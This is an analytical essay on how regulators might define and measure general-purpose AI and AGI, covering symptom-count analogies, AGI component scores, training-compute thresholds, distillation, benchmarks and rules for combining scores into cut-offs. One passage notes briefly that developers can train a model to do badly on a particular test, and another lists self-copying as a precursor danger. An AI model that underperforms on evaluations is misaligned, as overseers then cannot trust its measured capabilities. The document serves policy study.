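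Because the rule requires a core symptom, no weighted sum can reproduce it. Number the seven other symptoms from 1 to 7. Ann has depressed mood and symptoms 1, 2, 3 and 4, and Ben has loss of interest and symptoms 1, 2, 5 and 6, so both qualify. Cara has both core symptoms and symptoms 1 and 2, which is one too few. Dan has symptoms 1 to 6 but doesn't qualify because he has no core symptom. Counted together, Ann and Ben's symptoms are the same as Cara and Dan's, so the two pairs have equal combined scores whatever the weights. But if Ann and Ben both reached a pass mark that Cara and Dan both missed, Ann and Ben's combined score would have to be higher. A rule-maker who wants a condition of this kind therefore has to write it separately from the score.

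Symptoms vary this widely in real patients too. Fried and Nesse (2015), in *Depression Is Not a Consistent Syndrome*, found 1,030 symptom profiles among 3,703 patients at the start of a large treatment study. (The number can exceed 227 because they split some symptoms into several.) The most common profile described only 1.8 per cent of the patients. A drug that works well for some profiles may therefore look weak when researchers average its effects over everyone with the diagnosis.

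The rule also leaves room for disagreement about its parts. In *DSM-5 Field Trials in the United States and Canada, Part II* (2013), Regier, Narrow and colleagues had two clinicians interview the same patients separately. Their agreement on major depression had a kappa of only 0.28, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. Two clinicians who agree on the list can still differ over whether a patient is tired "nearly every day", and patients may describe themselves differently from one interview to the next. In *Method Matters* (2015), Chmielewski, Clark and colleagues found that these differences between interviews are a large source of disagreement. Across several diagnoses, kappa averaged about 0.80 when the second clinician judged a recording of the first interview, but 0.47 when they held a new one. Similarly, an evaluator who re-marks saved answers from an AI model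 will find more agreement than one who runs the test again.

Kendler and Gardner (1998), in *Boundaries of Major Depression*, tested the validity of the five-symptom cutoff by studying female twins. Women with more symptoms were more likely to have later episodes, and their twins were more likely to have depression too. But the risk rose gradually, with no jump at five. Kendler and Gardner suggested that the diagnosis may be a convention imposed on a continuum. The symptom count is therefore informative about patients, but the choice of five as the cutoff is much like setting the voting age at eighteen.

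### Ten components of general intelligence

"Artificial general intelligence" (AGI) usually means AI that matches people across a wide range of intellectual tasks, but people disagree about the details. The Institute for Law & AI's *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance* reviews 101 definitions of 69 terms for advanced AI. It also distinguishes three reasons to define such terms: to build AI, to study its effects and to regulate it.

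*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) offers the most detailed list of components. It defines AGI as AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and strong as those of a well-educated adult. The components come from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed by studying which abilities go together in people's test results. One version of that theory lists 16 broad abilities. As *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) explains, Hendrycks and colleagues left out six physical or sensory ones, such as smell and touch, and formed ten domains from the rest.

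Each domain is worth 10 per cent of the total. The table gives the published scores for two models that newer systems have since replaced, and alternative weights from Reynolds's *From Checklists to Clusters* (2025).

| Domain | GPT-4 (2023), out of 10 | GPT-5 (2025), out of 10 | Weight in Reynolds, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 | 13 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 | 12 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 | 13 |
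| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 | 14 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 | 12 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 | 7 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 | 8 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 | 8 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Total | 27 | 57 | 100 |

A system counts as AGI only if it scores 100 per cent, which requires full marks in all ten domains. The weights therefore make no difference to which systems pass, and the weighted sum works as a set of necessary conditions. This is strict for a family-resemblance concept. A well-educated deaf adult could lose most of the marks for auditory processing, yet nobody would doubt her general intelligence. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that 100 per cent describes a highly proficient person who has mastered everything tested, not just anyone with a degree.

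The weights do matter below 100 per cent, especially to a legislature that attached a duty to a score of 60. Reynolds objects that equal weights penalise failures equally even when some are more serious. For example, a slow system can still learn, but one that retains nothing can't build on its experience. Reynolds would base the weights largely on how strongly each ability correlates with general intelligence in people. However, Reynolds's illustrative weights in the table assign only 7 per cent to long-term storage, so a system that stores nothing would lose less than it does under equal weights, and GPT-5's total would rise from 57 to about 64. Correlations among people may also be a poor guide to machines. GPT-5 had full marks in mathematics and none for storing memories, which would be an extraordinary combination in a person.

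Equal weights aren't neutral either, because they depend on how someone divides the list. The source theory treats long-term storage and retrieval as one broad ability. If Hendrycks and colleagues had kept them together and weighted the resulting nine domains equally, GPT-5 would have scored about 61 on the same test results.

Hendrycks and colleagues say that other weights could be reasonable, and they warn against relying on the total. A system that scored 90 per cent overall but zero for memory storage would have a kind of amnesia, so they recommend publishing all ten scores. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (Fourati, 2025) combines the same scores in a way that penalizes such gaps, which cuts GPT-5's total to 24 per cent. Reynolds also objects to testing a system only once. If a model scores 70 per cent on reasoning today and 30 per cent on similar problems tomorrow, the first score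 overstates what it can do.

### Agreement on the list, disagreement on the case

Other definitions of AGI do not use this list. Aguilera Briones took the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks, and checked it against five families of definition using evidence from 2024 and 2025. Only definitions based on task performance supported the claim. It failed under definitions based on levels of capability, on human psychology, or on how efficiently a system learns new skills. It could not be judged under economic definitions without data on how far AI replaces workers. One person chose and scored the definitions, so others might place some differently. However, more test results would not remove the conflict, because the definitions measure different things.

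People who publicly claim that AGI has arrived often don't define it. In September 2026, after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang announced that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman said he personally thought so too. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither man specified a definition, a test or a threshold. Anyone who sets a threshold on a test also has to specify the software that connects the model to it, because that software can change the score. On ARC-AGI-3, in which AI agents explore unfamiliar environments and work out what to do, Astra scored 62.7 per cent with the standard software and 99.9 per cent with software that preserved its reasoning state between requests.

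Researchers agree more on some components of intelligence than on others. In *Research Community Perspectives on "Intelligence" and Large Language Models*, Højer, Jakobsen and colleagues (2025) surveyed researchers between November 2024 and January 2025 and received 303 complete responses. From a list of ten criteria of intelligence, more than 80 per cent of respondents chose generalization, adaptability and reasoning, but only 55 per cent chose achieving goals, 45 per cent interacting with an environment and 23 per cent having a body. Another 86 people started the survey without finishing it, and many of them stopped just before the questions about intelligence. Højer and colleagues take this as a sign that even interested researchers find the word hard to define.

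About 29 per cent of respondents agreed that the language models of the time were intelligent, including about 56 per cent of students and 23 per cent of senior researchers. These two groups chose much the same criteria for intelligence, so they probably disagreed about whether the models met them. For each of the three most popular criteria, between 54 and 59 per cent of respondents thought that the models didn't meet it, and 62 per cent thought that no adequate test of intelligence existed. The respondents were mostly academics who chose to take part, and models have changed a great deal since. The lack of an accepted test is a more lasting problem, because a regulator can't enforce a criterion without a way to check it.

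Regulators also need components they can observe before any harm occurs. *The Problem with Defining an “AGI Ban” by Outcome (a lawyer’s take)* criticizes proposals to ban any AI that could lead to human extinction, because a court could confirm that a system fitted the description only after the disaster. The lawyer prefers the approach of nuclear agreements, which set limits on precursors, such as 8 kilograms of plutonium. For AI, the precursors might include a system's ability to copy itself without help or to acquire resources on a large scale. These abilities would need definitions and tests. Without these, the lawyer expects policymakers to choose whatever is easiest to measure, which is probably training compute.

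## Choosing a measure: training compute as a stand-in for capability

Training compute is easy to measure, but it is only a proxy for what a model can do. A proxy used in regulation has to meet four requirements. It has to track the property that matters, which here is capability. Officials have to be able to measure it before they need to act. Developers shouldn't be able to lower it without making the model less capable. And outsiders have to be able to check it independently of the developer.

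Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, made the original case that compute meets such demands better than any other measure. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) returned to the question in a report for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, also called *Training Compute Thresholds*. Heim co-wrote both, so the second is not an independent check on the first.

### Counting the operations

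A language model is a large set of numbers, called parameters, that a developer adjusts by running the model on text. The text comes in tokens, which are words or parts of words. For each token, the computer first runs the model forwards to predict what comes next, which takes about two operations per parameter (a multiplication and an addition). It then works backwards to find out how to adjust the parameters, which takes about four more. This gives a simple formula:

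```
training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens
```

Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters and learned from about 15.6 trillion tokens.

```
6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25
```

A more detailed calculation by Erben and colleagues gives 4.06 × 10^25, so the short formula's result is only about 6 per cent too low. That result is 380 times 10^23, the figure above which the European Commission normally treats a model that generates text, images or video as general-purpose, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*. It is also 3.8 times the 10^25 at which the EU presumes "systemic risk", and 38 per cent of the 10^26 in a since-revoked 2023 US executive order.

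Someone who doesn't know a model's design can estimate its training compute from the hardware, by multiplying the number of chips, their top speed, the fraction of that speed they achieved and the length of the run. Meta used 16,384 chips that can each do about 10^15 operations a second. At 40 per cent of top speed, the training run would take about 67 days. An inspector who knew the chips and the dates but not the fraction, which is usually between 20 and 60 per cent, would estimate a total between 1.9 × 10^25 and 5.7 × 10^25 operations. That range is wide, but she would still know which of the three thresholds the model had crossed. Erben and colleagues compared the two methods on 23 models with enough published detail to use both, and found that the results differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average.

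Deciding which operations to count is harder. Erben and colleagues would include operations that directly update the final model and those that produce training data tailored to its current state. They would exclude operations spent on abandoned trial runs or on producing data that other developers could reuse. The choice can greatly change the total. AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself, needed about 5.4 × 10^13 operations to choose each move and about 10^11 to learn from it. A count that excluded self-play would leave out more than 99 per cent of the operations.

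### The case for a first filter

Heim and Koessler want regulators to use compute to identify models that deserve a closer look, and to base most decisions about safeguards on later tests. Compute's main advantage is that developers can estimate it before training, when there is no model to test yet. A developer about to spend millions of dollars on a training run plans it carefully, and Erben and colleagues think the developer would typically know one to three weeks before the main run that the model will cross a threshold.

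Compute is also fairly hard to manipulate in the short run. With a given training method, a developer that uses fewer operations gets a weaker model. Test scores are easier to manipulate, because a developer can train a model to do badly on a particular test without weakening it much otherwise. Cloud companies that rent out chips record usage for billing, so outsiders can partly check the total without anyone inspecting the model. These checks are limited because about 75 per cent of data centres are outside Europe, some developers own their chips, and others could split a run between several suppliers.

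Training compute is only loosely related to risk. Models trained with more compute predict text better, in a regular pattern known as a scaling law. Models that predict text better tend to do better at other tasks, and more capable models can do more damage if misused. Each link is imperfect, so Heim and Koessler call compute a "very crude proxy for risk". Suppose, for illustration, that each link had a correlation of 0.8 and each stage depended only on the one before. The correlation between compute and risk would then be 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 0.51.

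They argue that a crude measure like training compute should trigger cheap duties that a regulator can lift later, such as notification and testing, while expensive safeguards should depend on a more precise measure. The US Environmental Protection Agency similarly checks whether a contaminant exceeds a set concentration before it assesses the risk in full. A compute threshold also spares small developers, because large training runs are expensive. At 2024 prices, renting the chips cost about $7 million for a run of 10^25 operations and about $70 million for a run of 10^26.

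A first filter can tolerate many false alarms because the second stage corrects them. Misses are more serious, since a dangerous model below the compute threshold may never reach that stage. A change that lets developers build dangerous models with less compute therefore weakens this argument more than a harmless model above the threshold does.

### More capability from fewer operations

Developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less compute. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the compute needed to predict text at a given level of accuracy halved about every 8 months between 2012 and 2023 (95 per cent confidence interval 5 to 14 months). If the trend continued, a level of performance that once took 10^25 operations would need far fewer three years later, but it is unclear how many.

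| Halving time | Compute needed after three years |
|---|---|
| 5 months | 7 × 10^22 |
| 8 months | 4 × 10^23 |
| 14 months | 1.7 × 10^24 |

At the fast end, the model would fall below even the figure for general-purpose AI. Other estimates are no closer together. Hernandez and Brown (2020) found a halving time of 16 months for image recognition, while Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, guessed in January 2025 that efficiency was improving about fourfold a year, a halving time of 6 months. None of these figures measures a dangerous ability directly, and Erben and colleagues consider the necessary experiments prohibitively expensive to run on the largest models.

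The threshold should fall over time if the aim is to catch every model with a certain level of ability. It should rise if the aim is to catch only the most advanced models of the day, because developers have used their efficiency gains to build bigger models, and the compute behind notable models grew four- to fivefold a year between 2018 and 2024. Erben and colleagues prefer the second aim. They recommend raising the EU threshold to 10^26, so that officials can concentrate on the 10 to 20 most advanced models, and reviewing it twice a year.

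But a model that can help a novice make a pathogen doesn't become harmless when a better one comes out. Erben and colleagues reply that society may develop defences in the meantime, and that the Commission can designate a smaller model individually. They give the same answer to Sara Hooker, a computer scientist who objected in 2024 that small models often outperform larger ones. This answer depends on how well officials can find such models, and the filter was supposed to do that for them.

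Much of the recent progress has come from work that developers do after the main training run. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that this work can improve a model as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would, though it usually cost only about 1 per cent as much as the main run. Erben and colleagues describe an experiment in which about 2 per cent more compute raised a small model's score on school mathematics problems from 45 to 68 per cent. Heim and Koessler would leave this work out of the compute count, partly because developers repeat it so often, and would instead allow for it when setting the threshold.

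Another technique, distillation, trains a small "student" model to imitate a large "teacher". The student is usually weaker than the teacher but stronger than you would expect from its own training. Suppose a student with 10 billion parameters learns from 10 trillion tokens, and Llama 3.1 405B processes each token once to provide predictions for the student to imitate. The teacher runs only the forward step, which takes two operations per parameter for each token.

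| What counts | Total |
|---|---|
| The student's own training | 6 × 10^23 |
| The above, plus running the teacher | 8.7 × 10^24 |
| The above, plus training the teacher | 4.7 × 10^25 |

The student crosses 10^25 only if the regulator counts the teacher's own training. Erben and colleagues would count it here. They would leave it out if the teacher instead wrote ordinary text that other developers could reuse, although they note that the preamble to the EU's AI Act lists generating synthetic data among the activities that count.

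Users can also get better results from a finished model by using more computation on each answer, for example by letting it reason at length or by taking the best of a hundred attempts. Erben and colleagues leave this computation out of the training total because it happens after the developer has finished its work. That is a sensible limit on what a developer has to report, but the same training total can then correspond to quite different abilities. For example, GPT-6 Astra's two very different scores on ARC-AGI-3 came from the same trained model.

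In September 2025 Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, estimated that OpenAI had probably used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5, released about six months before GPT-5. GPT-5 was stronger on most tests, so ranking the two by compute would put the weaker model first. Epoch AI thought OpenAI had used less compute because it had found it could gain more by refining a smaller model than by training a larger one. Epoch AI expected the next generation to use more compute again.

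Erben and colleagues warned that compute thresholds would become useless if developers kept reusing existing models and improved them only through refinement that takes little compute. They saw no sign of this in their study, part of a project that ran from September 2024 to June 2025. GPT-5 came out after the project ended, in August 2025. One reversal, based on outside estimates, doesn't show that the link between compute and capability has broken. But it happened at the frontier, where Erben and colleagues wanted regulators to rely on the link most.

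### How many models are above the line

A regulator also needs to know how many models a threshold will catch. Epoch AI searched recent releases, leaderboards and the most-downloaded open models, and identified 33 that had probably taken at least 10^25 operations to train. It could not rule out another 22. The newest models on the list date from about spring 2025, and developers have released many large ones since. The count also depends on what qualifies as a separate model, and Epoch AI doesn't separately count versions built on the same training run.

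Many of the entries are guesses, because companies disclose little. Where it had no better information, Epoch AI estimated compute from a model's test scores. On models whose compute was known, this method was off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Epoch AI did not try it on "reasoning" models such as OpenAI's o1, because the extra computation they use for each answer also affects their scores. Of the 33 models, 25 have a numerical estimate, and only two of those, Grok-3 and Claude Opus 4, exceed 10^26. Epoch AI labels the figure for Claude Opus 4 speculative.

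The number of models above a fixed threshold grows quickly. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecasts between 103 and 306 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028. Erben and colleagues made forecasts for three dates between August 2025 and August 2026, with confidence intervals that ranged from 25 to 2,007 models. For 10^26, Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 notable models by the start of 2027, with a plausible range of 10 to 80, and more than 200 by the start of 2030. When Epoch AI published that projection, at least 324 models had already passed 10^23.

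An agency that planned for 30 models and had 300 to test would have to test each one less thoroughly or raise the threshold. So the Commission's choice of threshold partly determines how many evaluators it needs to hire.

### Staying just below the line

Thresholds change the behaviour of the people they apply to. French labour law is a well-known example. Many duties, such as setting up a works council, started when a firm had 50 employees. *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen, 2016) studied French firms between 1995 and 2007 and found that more than twice as many had 49 employees as had 50. Without the law, one would expect almost equal numbers. Economists call such a pile-up bunching. The study estimated that the duties cost firms the equivalent of a 2.3 per cent tax on labour.

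Some of these firms had probably stopped hiring, but others may only have reported fewer employees than they had. Askenazy, Breda and colleagues (2022) found much less bunching in payroll records than in the headcounts that firms declared. A regulator who sees bunching below a threshold therefore has to find out whether people changed what they did or how they counted it.

AI developers could stay below the 10^25 threshold by cutting training or by creative accounting. A company that planned a run of 1.05 × 10^25 operations could stop 5 per cent early and lose very little. Meta would have had to give up almost three-quarters of Llama 3.1 405B's training, so developers are likely to make real cuts only to models that are already close to the threshold. Creative accounting could work for models much further above it. If a developer trained ten models with 10^25 operations each and joined them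 into one, adding the runs would give 10^26. Erben and colleagues would normally count only the largest run, because joining models seldom adds their abilities together. They acknowledge that a developer could hide operations this way, but know of no evidence that it is common.

Nobody seems to have measured bunching in AI. The French study used records of a whole country's firms, whereas Epoch AI's list has a few dozen models and includes only those thought to be above the threshold. Estimates that could be wrong by a factor of 2.2 are also too imprecise to separate a model just below 10^25 from one just above it. Individual cases prove little either. Meta reported slightly less than 10^25 operations for Movie Gen, a video model released in 2024, but this is weak evidence that it was avoiding the threshold, because it released Llama 3.1 405B, at almost four times the threshold, in the same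 year.

Erben and colleagues suggest investigating any model that performs unusually well for its declared compute. This could expose false reports, but it would also flag every developer that had found a more efficient method. Erben and colleagues also want protected channels for whistleblowers, who could tell inspectors whether a developer had misreported its compute or trained more efficiently.

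A compute threshold can influence research even if nobody cheats. Developers near the threshold have a reason to drop a promising method if it uses more operations than another, whether or not it produces safer models.

### Counting users and testing for harm

The main alternatives to training compute are counting a model's users and testing it directly for harmful behaviour. Both capture things that compute measures poorly, but neither can be done as early.

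| | Training compute | Number of users | Safety benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracks danger | Loosely | For harms that grow with use | For the harms tested |
| Available | Before training | After release | After training |
| Main way to manipulate it | Move work outside the count | Split a product into several | Train for the test |
| Who can check it | Chip suppliers, in part | Auditors with account records | Testers with access |

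Reach, the number of people or businesses that use a model, is a good measure for harms that increase with every user. If a chatbot gives bad medical advice once in 10,000 conversations, the number of people it hurts depends on how widely it is used. EU law already places extra duties on online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, and the AI Act lists availability to 10,000 registered business users in the EU among the grounds for treating a model as high-impact. Heim and Koessler see user numbers as a useful addition to compute but not a replacement for it, because nobody knows them before release. User numbers are also a poor measure of the danger from a model that helps one person build a weapon. Once a developer has published a model's files, it can no longer count the people who run copies.

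Safety benchmarks are standard sets of tests for harmful behaviour, such as helping with a cyberattack. *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks* (Vanschoren, 2025) argues that regulators need them because a model can be dangerous without being among the most capable overall. It proposes a safety trigger alongside a capability trigger. To limit costs, developers would run the most expensive tests only on models that had reached a set level of capability or were intended for high-risk uses.

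The tests are not yet good enough to do this alone. Vanschoren cites a survey of 144 sets of safety tests. Many measure a single narrow behaviour, and many contain questions written by AI models, which can be unreliable. Tests for cyberattacks are fairly mature, while those for harmful manipulation are at an early stage. Under his plan to save money, a distilled model with few users and modest general scores could also avoid the expensive tests, so regulators would need some other reason to examine it, such as a tip-off or an incident.

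## Combining scores and placing the cut-off: the case of general-purpose AI

A regulator can use training compute to choose which models to examine first, but not to determine whether a model is "general-purpose". The EU's AI Act reserves that label for models with "significant generality" that competently perform a wide range of tasks. To decide this by testing, someone has to choose the tests, turn thousands of right and wrong answers into a few scores, combine the scores, and set a cut-off. Burden, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) worked through these steps for the Joint Research Centre in *A Framework for General-Purpose AI Model Categorisation*. They left the final cut-off to the authorities but tried a range of cut-offs on 15 real models.

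### From answers to an ability score

Burden and colleagues began with a list of 14 abilities that earlier researchers had compiled, and kept four domains as a minimum for a general-purpose model:

- attention and search, or finding the relevant items in a stream of information;
- comprehension and expression;
- conceptualisation, learning and abstraction, which includes generalising from examples;
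- quantitative and logical reasoning.

They left out abilities such as moving about in the physical world, because a model can do much intellectual work without them. They accept that other selections would be defensible. Theirs has no domain for factual knowledge, and it favours breadth across fields over breadth within one. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) points out that the Act doesn't specify whether generality within a single field is enough. ESM3 works with proteins, so it could be very versatile within biology and still do badly on reading and logic.

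The study recommends measuring the four domains with ADeLe ("annotated demand levels"), a set of tests that Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) built from 16,108 existing test items and presented in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*. The four researchers who wrote the Joint Research Centre study also worked on ADeLe, so their recommendation is not an independent endorsement.

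Each item in ADeLe has a level from 0 to 5 on each of 18 scales, and each scale measures how much of a particular ability the item demands. A puzzle about where a girl will look for a marble that someone moved while she was away might be level 4 for understanding other minds and level 0 for arithmetic. OpenAI's GPT-4o, which is also one of the 15 models in the study, assigned the levels by following written guidelines. Five people agreed on levels for a sample of items, and GPT-4o's levels had an average correlation of 0.86 with theirs.

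The evaluator then works out a model's ability in one domain as follows.

1. Run the model on all the items.
2. At each level of the chosen demand, keep only the items on which no other demand is higher.
3. Calculate the share of those items that the model gets right at each level.
4. Fit a falling S-shaped curve to the shares, and find the level at which it crosses 50 per cent. That level is the model's ability.

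Llama 3.1 405B has an ability score of 4.3 in knowledge of the natural sciences. This score has an advantage over an ordinary average, which depends on the mix of questions. Llama got 62 per cent of the relevant items right. Zhou and colleagues calculate that if someone repeated the 699 hardest items 500 times, Llama's average would drop below 40 per cent, but its ability score would still be 4.3. Microsoft's *ADeLe* reports that the same model can score above 90 per cent on one test of "reasoning" and below 15 per cent on a more demanding one.

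The 50 per cent mark is a convention from psychometrics that reflects a judgment about what counts as being able to do something. Suppose model A's curve crosses 50 per cent at level 4.1 but falls slowly, while model B's crosses at 3.9 and falls steeply. By this convention, A has the higher ability. But if we required 80 per cent success, A might manage only level 2.7 and B level 3.4, so anyone who needs a tool to work most of the time would prefer B.

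The meaning of the levels in human terms is also unclear. Burden and colleagues would like to calibrate them so that about one person in 10 can solve an item at level 1, one in 100 at level 2, and so on. Confirming level 5 directly would mean testing about 100,000 people, so they suggest extrapolating from easier items or recruiting specialists. Until someone calibrates the levels, nobody can use human performance to justify a cut-off of 4.0. On the proposed calibration, only one person in 10,000 could solve a level 4 item, which would be a higher standard than the word "competently" suggests.

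### Four scores and one verdict

Suppose a model scores 5, 5, 5 and 2 in the four domains and the cut-off is 4. The last column of the table shows how low the fourth score could go before the model failed.

| Rule | Calculation | Verdict | Lowest passing fourth score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | (5 + 5 + 5 + 2) / 4 = 4.25 | Pass | 1 |
| Geometric mean | fourth root of 5 × 5 × 5 × 2 = 3.98 | Fail | 2.05 |
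| Harmonic mean | 4 / (1/5 + 1/5 + 1/5 + 1/2) = 3.64 | Fail | 2.5 |
| At least three of four | three scores reach 4 | Pass | 0 |
| All four | 2 is below 4 | Fail | 4 |

The rules disagree about how far strength in three domains can make up for weakness in the fourth. The three means belong to one family, which Fourati uses to combine scores for general intelligence:

```
mean = ((s1^p + s2^p + ... + sn^p) / n)^(1/p)
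```

Setting p to 1 gives the arithmetic mean, and setting it to −1 gives the harmonic mean. The result approaches the geometric mean as p approaches 0, and the lowest score as p approaches −∞.

A single score of zero makes the stricter means zero, so Fourati replaces zeros with a floor of one millionth. GPT-5, which scored zero for storing memories, then has a geometric mean of 16 per cent. A floor a thousand times smaller would reduce this to about 8 per cent, and one a thousand times larger would raise it to about 31 per cent. A regulator who adopted the geometric mean would have to justify the floor as well as the cut-off.

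The choice of rule should depend on what the label is for. If developers of general-purpose models have extra duties because other companies build those models into many products, one weak domain hardly reduces the need for those duties, and the arithmetic mean or the three-of-four rule seems right. If the label were a certificate that buyers relied on, requiring a pass in all four domains would make more sense. Burden and colleagues suggest the geometric or harmonic mean for a regulator who wants to apply the label more cautiously. This protects developers from needless duties but makes the regulator more likely to miss a model that should be covered.

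### Fifteen models and a cut-off of 4.0

The table gives the study's results for the eight highest-scoring models. Newer systems have since replaced all 15 models in the study, so the results are useful as a test of the method but not as a guide to current models.

| Model | Arithmetic | Geometric | Harmonic |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o1 | 5.33 | 5.26 | 5.19 |
| OpenAI o1-mini | 4.44 | 4.42 | 4.40 |
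| DeepSeek-R1 distilled, 32 billion parameters | 4.40 | 4.37 | 4.34 |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled, 14 billion parameters | 4.13 | 4.11 | 4.09 |
| GPT-4o | 3.90 | 3.87 | 3.84 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.73 | 3.71 | 3.70 |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled, 7 billion parameters | 3.68 | 3.66 | 3.64 |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 3.63 | 3.60 | 3.58 |

The other seven had arithmetic means between 0.57 and 2.85.

For these models the choice of mean hardly matters. The arithmetic and harmonic means never differ by more than 0.14, and the same models pass under all three means at cut-offs of 3.0, 3.5, 3.75, 4.0 and 4.5. Burden and colleagues therefore favour the arithmetic mean as the simplest. The choice makes little difference here because the models' scores were fairly even across the domains. It would matter for a model with scores like 5, 5, 5 and 2.

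The position of the cut-off matters much more. Eight models pass at 3.0 or 3.5, five at 3.75, four at 4.0, and only o1 at 4.5. Burden and colleagues also tried counting how many scores reached the cut-off, and found that requiring one more or one fewer could change whether several models passed. They suggest requiring three out of four domains as one possible rule, because even the best models are weak in some areas.

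They describe 4.0 as a level that seems to capture the models people intuitively regard as general-purpose, and give GPT-4o as an example. But in their own table GPT-4o scores below 4.0 on all three means, so a regulator who adopted that threshold would exclude it. Llama 3.1 405B also falls short on all three, while a distilled model with 14 billion parameters passes.

Lowering the cut-off to 3.9 would include GPT-4o, but no cut-off could include GPT-4o and exclude the 14-billion-parameter model, which ranks higher. Anyone who is sure that GPT-4o was the more general model would have to change the domains, the tests or the method of combining scores.

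The choice of domains probably explains much of this result. Zhou and colleagues found that a model's knowledge depends mostly on its size, whereas training in step-by-step reasoning improves logic and mathematics even in small models. The four domains reward reasoning but not knowledge, which favours a small distilled model. Over all 16,108 items, many of which require specialist knowledge, GPT-4o was slightly ahead, with 71.3 per cent right against the distilled model's 69.8 per cent.

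The ranking may also be right and the intuition wrong. Many people used GPT-4o, so they may have mistaken its fame for generality. The study offers no way to decide between these explanations.

### A reference model as the bar

The AI Act places further duties on general-purpose models with "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. This standard is relative, so a narrower companion study, *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models* (Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren, 2025), uses an existing model as the threshold.

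Their worked example has 33 models and four benchmarks: MMLU-Pro (multiple-choice questions on many subjects), GPQA-diamond (very hard science questions), the hardest level of MATH, and HumanEval (short programming tasks). They combine the results by principal components analysis. This method first puts each benchmark on a common scale, by subtracting the models' average score and dividing by the spread of their scores. It then finds the weighted sum on which the models differ most. Hobbhahn and colleagues interpret that sum as general capability, and it accounted for 69 per cent of the variation between models. With each benchmark score written as a fraction of 1, the formula is:

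```
score = 2.60 × MMLU-Pro + 3.27 × GPQA-diamond
      + 2.30 × MATH + 1.98 × HumanEval − 5.25
```

GPT-4o's results were 0.735, 0.439, 0.476 and 0.902, for a combined score of about 0.98, or 0.99 with unrounded weights. If GPT-4o's score is the cut-off, nine of the 33 models qualify, including GPT-4o.

A point on GPQA-diamond counts for more than a point on HumanEval mainly because the models' scores on GPQA-diamond were closer together. The weights are not judgments about which skills matter most. After allowing for the spread, each benchmark contributes between 23 and 26 per cent. A plain average would therefore give much the same ranking, and Hobbhahn and colleagues offer a version of it as a simpler alternative.

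The weights also depend on which models are in the table. The ADeLe Team, the group behind Zhou and colleagues' tests, objected to this in a 2026 note. If nearly every model of a generation has some ability, that ability doesn't explain the differences between them, so the analysis won't find it. Published analyses of this kind have found one, two or three underlying abilities, depending on the models and benchmarks. An ADeLe score, by contrast, depends only on the model's own answers.

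The objection is weaker over a few months. When Hobbhahn and colleagues removed 20 of the 33 models at random, the ranking barely changed. They also recommend revising the benchmarks and the cut-off every six months. This suits a category that the law defines by comparison with the latest models, but for a fixed danger, a moving cut-off has the same drawback as a rising compute threshold.

Hobbhahn and colleagues would test models in stages to save money. In their example, a model that scored below 65 per cent on MMLU-Pro would need no further tests. This rule could exempt a capable model by mistake. In their own data, DeepSeek-R1, a strong reasoning model, came 31st out of 33 because it kept reaching its limit on output length before it gave an answer. DeepSeek-V3, the model R1 was built from, came fifth. R1 scored only 50 per cent on MMLU-Pro, so it would have skipped the later tests. Hobbhahn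 and colleagues point out the fault themselves and present the example as a proof of concept, but under a real rule the developer would have had little reason to report the mistake.

### Three ways to justify a cut-off

Both studies rely on reference cases. The rule-maker picks models that clearly belong in the category and models that clearly don't, then sets the cut-off between them. This lets people without technical training argue about examples they know. A single reference case limits the cut-off on only one side, and two still leave a range. If GPT-4o, with a mean of 3.90, must pass and Llama 3.2 11B, with a mean of 2.63, must fail, any cut-off above 2.63 and up to 3.90 will do. Reference cases also go out of date. Hobbhahn and colleagues wrote that by July 2025 OpenAI's o1 or Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 would have been a more realistic bar than GPT-4o.

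The sociologist Charles Ragin developed a second method, which he set out in *Redesigning Social Inquiry* (2008). He treats a category as a fuzzy set, to which a case can belong to any degree from 0 to 1. The researcher chooses three anchor points: a score at which a case is fully in the set (membership of about 0.95), a score at which it is fully out (about 0.05), and a crossover at which it is as much in as out (0.5). A formula fills in the rest:

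```
above the crossover:  x = 3 × (score − crossover) / (fully in − crossover)
below the crossover:  x = 3 × (score − crossover) / (crossover − fully out)
membership = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))
```

If a regulator chose 3, 4 and 5 as the anchors for "general-purpose", o1 would have a membership of 0.98, the 14-billion-parameter model 0.60, GPT-4o 0.43 and Llama 3.1 405B 0.31. GPT-4o's 0.43 means that it is a little more out of the category than in it, not that it has a 43 per cent chance of being general-purpose.

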